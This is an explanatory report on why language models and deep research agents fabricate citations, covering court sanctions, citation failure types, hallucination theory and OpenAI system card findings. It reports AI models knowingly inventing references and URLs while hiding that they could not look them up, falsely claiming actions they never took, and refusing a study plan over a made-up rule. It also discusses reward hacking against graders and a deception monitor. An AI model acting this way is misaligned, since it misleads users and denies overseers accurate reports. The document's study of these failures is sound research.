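# Fabricated citations by reasoning language models in research tasks

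## What a fabricated citation is and how research agents cite

A fabricated citation is a citation to a source that does not exist, such as an invented paper or web page. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, a passenger suing the airline Avianca over an injury, filed a submission in a New York federal court that cited court decisions that did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* that ChatGPT had made up six of them, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

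Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". At that time, it answered from its language model alone, without searching the web. Many current systems search the web before they answer, some for half an hour. Yet Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3 to 13% of the web addresses such systems cited had probably never existed.

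### From language models to research agents

A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It is trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. This training does not restrict the output to true claims, or even to claims that occur in the training text, so a model can invent quotations, papers and references, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. Training a model on more scientific text does not solve this problem. Galactica, a language model trained on some 48 million scientific papers and related texts, also fabricated references, and its makers withdrew its public demonstration shortly after release.

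A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. But the chain of thought is also generated text, so a paper's title that first appears there is no better supported by evidence than one that first appears in the answer.

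Neither kind of model needs a connection to the outside world. A search-augmented model runs a web search while answering a single question, and the software around it adds the results to the text that the model works from. A deep research agent plans, searches and reads over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. On a shared set of 100 research queries, Rao and colleagues counted between 3 and 24 cited web addresses per query for search-augmented models, 41 for OpenAI's deep research agent and 113 for Google's.

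OpenAI's deep research is one example of a research agent. It launched in ChatGPT on February 2, 2025, and takes 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The original version ran on an early form of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models; since February 2026 the agent has used a model based on GPT-5.2, according to Wikipedia's *ChatGPT Deep Research*. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that the original model learned to search, click, scroll and interpret files through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. A second model graded its responses against the known answer or, for tasks without one, a scoring guide.

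One of the sample tasks in the launch post asks for the compound studied in a 2012 article in *Scientific Reports*. The only other clues are that the article belongs to a set of conference proceedings and that the article does not mention plasmons. The published log is a trace, a record of what an agent searched for, received and opened. It alternates short notes on the agent's reasoning with entries for each search and page visit. The agent searches, opens a page, notes that the site may be blocking it, tries another search, finds four candidate articles and sets aside those about plasmons.

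The agent finishes by writing a report, in which it can cite specific sentences or passages from its sources. OpenAI's system card lists these inline links among its measures against hallucination, meaning false or invented output. OpenAI also conceded at launch that the agent can "sometimes" make up facts, Futurism reported. Readers can use the links to catch made-up facts only if the links themselves are accurate.

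### How a citation can fail

In an example with an invented claim and source, a report on road safety contains the sentence "Protected lanes cut cyclist injuries by 40%". It cites Moreau and Lindgren, "Protected Lanes and Cyclist Injury", *Journal of Street Design*, 2019, with a link and a short quotation, "injuries fell by two-fifths". Anyone who wants to rely on the sentence has to find out whether the paper exists, whether the model read it, and whether it supports the figure. People often treat these separate questions as one.

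The plainest failure is a fabricated citation, in which the cited paper does not exist. Moreau and Lindgren may be real researchers and the journal may be real, but they never wrote the article. Real details like these help make a fabricated citation convincing. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the made-up decision at the center of the Mata case, carried the names of three real federal judges, the docket number of a different case, and the volume and page reference of yet another.

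An altered reference cites a real paper but gets some details wrong. It may give the wrong year, leave out an author, or include a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article) that leads to something else. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a reference as altered rather than fabricated if the remaining details still uniquely identify the real work that the title points to. Under this rule, a citation with the wrong year would usually count as altered, but one with a wrong author list that points to a different real paper is fabricated.

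Some citations are hard to classify as real or fabricated. The Varghese opinion cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 appeals court decision. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 1996, but the volume and page given are those of a case involving the Miccosukee Tribe. Castel wrote that the case "does not exist as cited".

A citation's link can fail even when the cited paper exists. Rao and colleagues call a URL non-resolving if it returns an error or cannot connect. They then look for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy, the page once existed, and they call the address a stale URL. If it holds none, they call the address a hallucinated URL, though this is an inference because the archive has never copied the whole web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*,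 applied the same scheme and found hallucinated URLs even among addresses that a search engine had returned, so a URL with this label was not necessarily made up by the model.

A quotation can be invented even when its source is real. The paper might exist and the link might open it, but the words "injuries fell by two-fifths" appear nowhere in the text. The Varghese opinion, for example, quotes a sentence about the purpose of the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability, from *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real 1999 Supreme Court decision that does not contain that sentence.

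An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. For example, Moreau and Lindgren might have found a fall of 4%, or studied motorcyclists. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) points out that a writer can quote a paper word for word and still use it for a claim the paper does not support. The Mata papers also contain an example, in which the Varghese opinion cites *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about sanctions for attorney misconduct, as authority on bankruptcy.

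The last failure is a false account of the work behind the citation. The road safety report might add that the agent searched the journal's archive and read the article in full, when the trace contains no search or visit. Every detail of the reference could still be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that o3 "would sometimes make false claims about actions it had taken", and outside testers of deep research saw its chain of thought refer to tools that the system did not have. A model asked what a particular source says about a topic may also answer without disclosing that it never consulted the source. *From Hallucination to Scheming* treats this omission as a separate fault.

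As Rao and colleagues argue, whether a cited paper exists is logically the first question, because nobody can read a nonexistent paper or find support in it. But confirming that Moreau and Lindgren's article exists does not show whether it supports the 40% figure.

### Remembered and retrieved citations

A model can produce a reference in two ways. The first is to generate it from what the model retains from training in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Researchers call this parametric memory. The model doesn't look anything up, but generates the authors, title, journal and year as likely text. A citation made this way is a remembered citation, and it can be correct. When *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models released in 2026 without web search, 31.8% of responses were correct in every field and 35.3% were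 fabricated.

In the second route, a search tool returns results during the task, typically a title, a web address and an excerpt for each page, and the model copies the reference from them, producing a retrieved citation. Because the details come from outside the model, it is less likely to cite a wholly imaginary source.

Retrieved and remembered citations look the same in a finished report. Moreau and Lindgren (2019), for example, could be either. A reader can partly tell them apart by checking the trace, where a retrieved address appears in the search results before it appears in the report. All the citations in the Mata filing that came from ChatGPT were remembered, but a lawyer took them for retrieved ones.

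### Why access to search does not guarantee a retrieved citation

The model usually decides whether to search, and when it doesn't, it cites any outside sources from memory. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies, each with a search tool. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The developer's instructions explain some of such differences. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts, down from 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the gap between those two comes from the models themselves.

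A model that searches can still write a URL from memory. Amani and colleagues found that, across real conversations and controlled tests, from under 1% to about 5% of cited URLs had not appeared in the search results. They say that attributing these URLs to memory is approximate, because nobody outside the AI companies can inspect what the models learned.

Agents also rely on memory when choosing which pages to open. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial research, 26.7% of the pages that the model Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that had not appeared in any earlier search in the task. This is often sensible, as when an agent goes straight to the website of the US securities regulator, and the agent has received any page it opens successfully. But these requests failed significantly more often than requests for pages found by search, partly because some of the addresses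 did not exist.

OpenAI does not let deep research construct arbitrary URLs and visit them, so that a malicious web page cannot trick the agent into leaking private data through a URL. The rule governs browsing, and it seems not to have kept hallucinated URLs out of the reports completely, since Rao and colleagues found some among this agent's citations too.

Search tools also fail, and the model still has to respond. OpenAI tested this by disabling tools such as the browser, or making them return errors, and grading whether the answers were deceptive. The deception rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had trained to admit when it could not complete a task. Models may respond more honestly when a tool openly reports its failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models tools that always returned unusable data.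 None of the responses were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but dishonest responses reached 45.3% when it reported success and returned an empty, truncated or corrupted value. In the dishonest responses, the models either asserted values that the data could not support or declined and cited a made-up policy or limitation. The tools simulated internal company systems rather than web searches, but a research agent would face much the same problem if a page loaded normally and showed only half an abstract.

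After a search finds a paper, its details still have to be copied into a citation. In many systems, the model does this by generating the reference afresh with the search result in view, and it may corrupt the details, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns. In systems that divide the work among several agents, an agent can also corrupt citations when it condenses material for the next, according to *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's deep research, which described a real paper on turning questions into database queries but credited it to "Kulkarni", who did not write it. Someone named Kulkarni had published on the same subject, in a paper that the report did not cite. The model most likely put a name it remembered into a reference it had retrieved.

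The hardest case to detect is a claim made from memory with a retrieved source attached. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, distinguish a correct citation, where the cited passage supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the passage also helped to produce the claim. To tell them apart, they took questions that a model had answered when given retrieved passages, replaced a fact such as a date with a false one throughout those passages, and asked again. The model was using the passages if it now gave the false date, and answering from memory if it repeated the original one.

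Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same share as claims that came from the passages. These figures do not transfer to commercial research agents, because all six models were small open ones, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and the rates varied with how much the date was changed. In the experiment, the altered date exposed the mismatch between claim and passage. In ordinary use, the two would have agreed, and a reader who followed the link would have found a real page that supports the sentence, even though the model did not use that page to produce it.

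## How a model invents a reference from memory

When a model writes a citation from memory, it uses the text so far to give every possible next token a probability. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text that the model uses for the next step.

### Writing a reference field by field

Suppose a model has just written that protected lanes cut cyclist injuries by 40% and now has to cite a source. If one well-known study dominated the training text on the subject, nearly all the probability would go to its first author. Otherwise the probability is spread over the surnames of people who publish on road safety, and the model might pick Moreau. Lindgren could follow as the second author if the two have written together or merely work in the same field. The year 2019 is plausible for almost any paper on the topic. The title, "Protected Lanes and Cyclist Injury",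 takes its keywords from the sentence about injuries, and it makes the *Journal of Street Design* a likely place of publication.

The DOI is harder to guess. Its opening digits identify the publisher, so a model can infer them from the journal. The publisher chooses the rest, which a model can't infer from the title or the authors' names. A model that has not memorized the DOI can only produce a string in the right format.

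Every field of the reference is now plausible, but no step has checked that the fields belong to the same paper. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, found that many invented titles were mixtures of real ones. "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", for example, could come from one real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, describe a reference that a language model likely invented in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It credits Alex Brown and James Wilson with "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. The researchers found no such article and took the very ordinary names and journal title as signs that a language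 model had written the reference.

Small error rates add up over several fields. If a model gets each of five fields right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right in only 59% of references (0.9⁵). Another 33% have one wrong field, and 8% have two or more. Most of the references with errors would be altered references, since a reader can usually still find a paper from its title and authors when the year or DOI is wrong. Independent errors would spoil both the title and the authors in 1% of references, so they cannot account for fabrication rates of 20% or more.

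Errors in the different fields of a citation tend to occur together. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) checked 176 citations that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced for reviews of mental health research. Thirty-five (20%) were fabricated. Among the 141 that referred to real works, the authors were wrong in 15%, the journal in 15%, the title in 16%, the year in 23% and the DOI in 38%. If these errors had been independent, about 29% of the real citations would have had all five fields right, but 55% had no errors, even in the volume, issue and page numbers.

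The errors therefore cluster in the same citations. This is partly because the model did worse on some topics than on others, but the clustering also appears within a single review. In a general overview of depression, 26 of 34 real citations (76%) had no errors, whereas about 64% would have had none if errors in the five fields were independent. The model seems to have learned some papers almost completely and guessed much of the detail for others. A fabricated citation would then be the extreme case, in which the model guesses everything. Even so, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated citations were valid and led to unrelated articles.

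### Facts that appear once in training

A statistical argument suggests that a base model, which has only been through pretraining (its initial training to predict text), cannot avoid some invention. A training text might contain ten references: four to paper A, three to paper B, and one each to papers C, D and E. Three of the ten (30%) are then to papers that appear only once. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 uses that 30% as an estimate of the chance that the next reference from the same source will be to a paper not yet seen.

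A model that predicts text well should therefore reserve about 30% of its probability for unseen papers. It cannot distinguish the real ones from invented ones, and there are vastly more possible titles than real ones, so almost all of the 30% goes to papers that do not exist. This does no harm while the model is only predicting text, but when it generates text, about 30% of its references will be invented.

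Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved that the rate of invented facts is at least the share of facts that appear once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match actual frequencies, just as it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain.

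Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They start from the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can be used for this by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, minus some correction terms. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with the birthdays of obscure people, the model sorts badly, so it must also generate errors.

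For such patternless facts, they show that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, and δ is the miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so with a billion training examples, the second and third terms are each about half a percentage point. If 20% of the examples were birthdays that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 19% of the time. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to this floor, so the floor could not be much higher in general.

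The proofs assume error-free training text. Errors in the text would add to the model's own, so this assumption makes the floor conservative. Other assumptions could make it too high. Kalai and Vempala require that no unseen fact be much more likely than the others, and they concede that models may hallucinate less when a document contains several facts, as real documents do. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that one version of their bound gives no information once the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by also assuming that probability is spread fairly evenly over the unseen facts.

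Calibration is the assumption that developers can change. Pretraining pushes a model towards it, because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and declined all others would never hallucinate, and it would not be calibrated in their sense. Post-training, which comes next, moves models away from calibration. GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy well before post-training and less well afterwards. So the floor applies to base models, not to the assistants and research agents that people use. Those still guess, partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

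Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that references also fit the theory less well than birthdays do. Authors, universities and publishers want papers to be found, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, a department's web page and several indexes. Few papers should therefore appear only once in training, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity" to invent titles. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to fit references into the same parameters as everything else it learns. The 2025 paper also covers this cause, with a separate bound for models that cannot represent the facts well enough.

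The theory may still explain errors in some parts of a reference. A paper's DOI probably appears in fewer places than its title, which would fit the high DOI error rate that Linardon and colleagues found. Kalai and Vempala also make an exception for very recent papers, which few other pages list yet. When Xu and colleagues had models generate references, the share with no matching title rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Part of that rise has a simpler explanation, which is that a model cannot have learned about papers published after its developers collected the training text.

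The assumption that training text is clean is also becoming less realistic. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. In 604 of the papers, they found citations that were untraceable or had seriously wrong details. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. Language models did not produce all of these citations, since some of the papers predate ChatGPT. But a model trained on such papers could learn an invented reference as if it were real, and repeat it.

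### Whether models can tell

A model's answers might still show signs that it is guessing. Agrawal and colleagues looked for such signs by asking models about references the models had generated. Six models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, each suggested five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. The researchers counted a title as real if a Bing search for the exact phrase returned any result. On a sample of 100 titles, four experts each agreed with at least 99 of these labels. By this measure, 47% of GPT-4's titles and 60 to 77% of the other models' titles were invented.

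The researchers then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who had written the work, and had the same model score how much the answers overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which separate witnesses to a real event should agree on details that nobody has prompted. For one title in their illustration, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the model answered twice that the paper existed, but gave a different set of authors each time it was asked who wrote it.

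The check worked fairly well for GPT-4, giving a real title a higher overlap score than an invented one about 88% of the time. Asking ten times whether the paper existed worked just as well for GPT-4, but questions about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. None of the methods worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model often contains enough information to avoid inventing a reference, and that better ways of generating text might use it.

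The check fails when an invented title strongly suggests a particular author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors all three times. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper if the model has learned the title but not the authors.

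Asking models to judge references from other sources has gone much worse. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references each, all from the conference papers. Average accuracy was 38%, although a model that answered "valid" every time would have scored 50%. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%, and it rejected 88% of the valid references along with all the invalid ones. Ignorance alone should not produce scores this far below chance, so the choice of references or the scoring may have contributed. The task also differed from that of Agrawal and colleagues, because the models had not written these references and nobody compared repeated answers. The result is a reason not to trust a model's single verdict on a bibliography, but it does not show that the repeated-question method fails.

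Research at the AI company Anthropic in 2025 suggests why a model might answer when it should decline. The researchers traced how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, contributed to its answers. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognizable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They found that one group of features promotes answers like "I cannot find a record of that" and is active by default whenever a user asks the model something. Features that respond to familiar people and topics suppress this group.

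When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognized the name, which suppressed its default of declining to answer, and it said "Basketball". When they asked the same question about Michael Batkin, the model did not recognize the name and declined to answer. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can produce false answers about papers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. For Karpathy, several of the features that signal a known answer were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the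 model declined to answer. The model probably recognized Karpathy's name, which was enough to weaken its default refusal even though it had not reliably learned what he had written.

This is a wrong attribution of a real paper, not a fabricated citation, but the same failure could also let the model invent a title. The evidence comes from a few prompts on one model, and the researchers had to alter the features strongly to get clear effects. Switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the circuit they describe is only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, according to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

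### What raises the rate

How often a model invents references depends heavily on the model and the subject. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, all released by September 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Of the 331,809 usable references they collected, 50% were invalid. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, at 14%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, at 95%. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5.

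The researchers counted a reference as valid if its title closely matched that of a real work and ignored the other fields, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass. In hand checks of 400 valid and 400 invalid references, the labels were right for all of the valid ones and 98% of the invalid ones. The researchers ran the models both with and without a combination of web search and prompts to reason step by step, so the rates don't purely measure memory. They report that neither this combination nor the length of the list had a consistent effect.

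The average rate of invalid references across the models ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's model ranged from 3% in computer vision to 53% in a miscellaneous category. Grok 4 Fast reached 100% in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining parts of the example papers in the prompt. When the researchers repeated a request, valid references recurred more often than invalid ones. The most frequent were famous papers, such as those that introduced NeRF, a method for building 3D scenes from photographs, and U-Net, a network for analyzing medical images.

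Fields differ in more than how much has been written about them, so Linardon and colleagues tried to isolate familiarity by staying within mental health. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o to write about three disorders, each with less public awareness and research than the one before. For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a specialized review of digital treatments, both with at least 20 citations.

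| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialized review | Real citations with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Across both reviews of each disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on depression, against 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. We would expect this if the model had seen papers on depression mentioned much more often in training. The evidence that narrow questions are riskier is weaker, because specialized reviews had a significantly higher rate only for binge eating disorder, and their rate was lower for body dysmorphic disorder. Each cell of the table also rests on a single generated review, so one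 bad review could change a result considerably. The overall rate of 20% is close to the 18% that Walters and Wilder (2023) found for GPT-4 in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, and well below the 55% they found for GPT-3.5.

The wording of a request also affects the references a model produces. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. They checked the references automatically against three databases. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while free-form requests more often led to unsupported claims. A plausible reason is that a model told to cite something can't leave the citation out when it has no suitable paper.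 The study is small, and "invalid or inconsistent" covers altered references as well as fabricated ones. The results also suggest that a low fabrication rate can be misleading, since a model may be making unsupported claims without citations.

Models cite famous papers most reliably, and they favor them. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that Algaba and colleagues found, in large-scale experiments, that models generating reference lists strongly prefer highly cited and recent works, short titles and prestigious journals. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references from ten models and found that the median real paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same four fields. Some of the gap arises because only real references count, and a model is more likely to get a famous paper right.

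Of the ten models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had the highest fabrication rates, and their real references were also the least famous. Models may fabricate more when they try to cite obscure papers instead of well-known ones, but ten models are too few to settle this. The preference for recent work carries a similar risk, because models have had the least chance to learn the newest papers.

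## What step-by-step reasoning and its training add

Unlike an ordinary model, a reasoning model writing a reference from memory can draft it in its chain of thought, note that it is unsure who wrote the paper, and leave the reference out of its answer. Researchers can also read the chain of thought for any doubts the model expressed. In the earliest published examples, the model sometimes expresses doubt and gives the invented references anyway.

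### Invented references in o1's reasoning

OpenAI (2024) described such examples in the September 2024 system card for o1-preview, the early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI gave the model about 100,000 synthetic prompts that imitated ChatGPT requests. A monitor (GPT-4o instructed to look for deception) then read each chain of thought and answer. Deception meant knowingly giving a user incorrect information, or leaving out something so important that the user could form a false belief.

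The monitor classified 102,443 responses and flagged 811 of them. In 389 (0.38% of all responses), the answer was wrong and the chain of thought contained some evidence that the model was aware of this. OpenAI called these intentional hallucinations. Another 183 answers were wrong without such evidence, and 18 were worded more confidently than the reasoning behind them. The monitor flagged the other 221 for fairly harmless reasons, such as an answer that broke off early.

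Intentional hallucinations arose mainly when users asked for articles, websites, books or similar sources. Without web search, o1-preview could not easily check whether a source existed, so it made up plausible ones. In one example, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. In its chain of thought, the model described what the references should look like, then added that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It gave the user twelve references. The first was a link to "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" on Sally's Baking Addiction, a real website. According to OpenAI, none of the twelve existed. The model did not tell the user that it could not look anything up.

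When OpenAI (2024) repeated the study that December for the full version of o1, the monitor flagged 180 responses. Of these, 43 (0.04% of all responses checked) were intentional hallucinations, about a ninth as many as before, and most again followed requests for references. The largest group, 91 responses, involved invented rules. For example, o1 refused to help with a study plan for a Chinese university because it reasoned that this would be cheating.

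The second card also has an example with an academic paper. After a long conversation about detectors, a user asked o1 to cite papers. The chain of thought already contains a full citation to Souza and Santos, "X-ray optics: Focusing and collimation techniques for synchrotron radiation", *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, 2018, with volume, issue and page numbers. OpenAI's researchers could not find the paper in a quick search. They write that the chain of thought suggests o1 knew it could not find references, but o1 does not say so in the excerpt they published. The excerpt shows that o1 invented the reference while reasoning, and provides little evidence of what o1 knew.

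These percentages are shares of all responses, including those to prompts that didn't ask for references. OpenAI did not publish how many prompts asked for references, and the rate among those could be much higher. If 1% of the prompts had asked for references and all 389 cases came from those prompts, o1-preview would have knowingly invented sources in 38% of its responses to them. If 10% had asked, the figure would be about 4%.

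The monitor's error rate is also unclear. OpenAI says the monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and honest responses. It flagged only 811 of the 102,443 responses in the sample, so its false-alarm rate there cannot have been much above 0.8%, far below the 8% that the accuracy figure might suggest.

The 92% figure therefore does not show how well the monitor performed in the study. It counts false alarms and missed cases together, in proportions that depend on the mix of examples in the test set. If half the examples were deceptive and the monitor raised no false alarms, 92% accuracy would mean it missed 16% of the deceptive ones. The 389 cases could include many false alarms, and the monitor could have missed many deceptive responses. OpenAI gives no accuracy figure for the further step of sorting flagged responses into intentional and unintentional.

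### Whether the model knew

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor caught no case of o1-preview deceiving a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request. But someone who asks for more brownie references wants real ones. When a user later asked o1-preview what people expect in this situation, it replied that they generally want valid links.

Readers of the system card have disagreed about whether the brownie answer was a knowing deception. The case for deception rests mainly on the wording of the chain of thought, which calls for "actual or plausible links" and then rules out actual ones, so "plausible" seems to mean "fake". Earlier models also invented references, but they had no chain of thought that could contain an instruction to do so. It is surprising that such an instruction still appeared after training meant to make reasoning lead to correct answers, which suggests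 that the training sometimes rewarded it.

The opposing argument is that a model can know a web address without being able to retrieve the page. Language models memorize many URLs. Sally's Baking Addiction has many brownie recipes, and when a skeptic of the deception reading asked GPT-4o about the page, it did not treat the link as fake. "Plausible" can also mean "reasonable". Someone who has never opened Wikipedia's article on brownies could probably still guess its address correctly. On this reading, o1-preview was trying to give the right address and guessed wrong.

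Even if the link was an honest guess, the answer was misleading because it presented the guess as a reference. Anyone can compare the two texts and confirm that the limitation appears in the chain of thought but not in the answer. It is harder to establish whether o1-preview had any information that this particular link was false. Researchers could ask the model about the link several times in separate sessions, as Agrawal and colleagues did with titles. If it consistently rejected links it had just supplied, the case for knowing deception would be stronger.

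Halstead and Westover report that o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, frequently produces intentional deception in its chain of thought when given difficult requests beyond its abilities. They argue that this could be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before they answer. They also propose other explanations, with experiments to tell them apart.

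A model's chain of thought may merely fit an answer it was likely to give anyway, which would weaken all these arguments because they treat the chain of thought as evidence of what led to the answer. A section added in April 2026 to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes mismatches between the model's reasoning and its answers. In tests of deliberate underperformance, the model sometimes clearly stated in its chain of thought that it should not use a hint, yet the hint still made a wrong answer more likely. In other tests, the model referred to a hint in its reasoning and appeared to use it, but a grader saw no effect on the answer. OpenAI thinks the grader may have missed subtle effects and can't rule out that the model overstated its use of the hint.

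Chains of thought are still useful evidence. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used an AI judge to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. When the judge could not see the chain of thought, its estimates of how often models concealed uncertainty were about three times less accurate. The models also seem largely unable to disguise long reasoning on request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in only 0.3% of chains 10,000 characters long. A remark like the one about brownies is therefore good evidence that the information was available while the model was writing its answer, but weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive.

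### Why grading can favor a guess

Rare facts impose a minimum error rate on a calibrated base model, and later training can further encourage guessing through the way answers are scored. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a reference with a 2% chance of being real.

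The result changes if a wrong answer costs c points. Answering now earns

p − (1 − p)c

on average, which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the grader can set the penalty at

c = t/(1 − t)

because c/(1 + c) then equals t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model knows when to abstain.

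The ranking of two small OpenAI models depends on the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly without web access. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. A test that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher by two points. If each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and its successor −4.

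A penalty discourages fabrication only if the grader detects it, and invented references are easy to miss. Suppose the grader catches a share d of fabricated references, deducts c points for each one it catches, and gives one point for each one it misses. A fabricated reference then scores (1 − d) − dc on average, which is positive when d is less than 1/(1 + c), or 1 − t in terms of the threshold t. If the threshold is 75% and the grader catches fewer than a quarter of fabricated references, inventing one scores higher on average than abstaining, even when the model assigns zero probability to the reference being real.

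This could explain the brownie example. If an AI grader without internet access judged o1-preview's answers by how good they looked, and never saw the chain of thought, a plausible link would have scored as high as a real one. The model could then have learned to aim for plausibility, and this aim would appear openly in its chain of thought because the grader did not penalize it there. OpenAI has not published enough about the training to confirm this, but it has described the general risk. In the o1 cards, it suggests that deception could emerge from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. In the GPT-5 card, it adds that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because a successful attempt earns a high reward.

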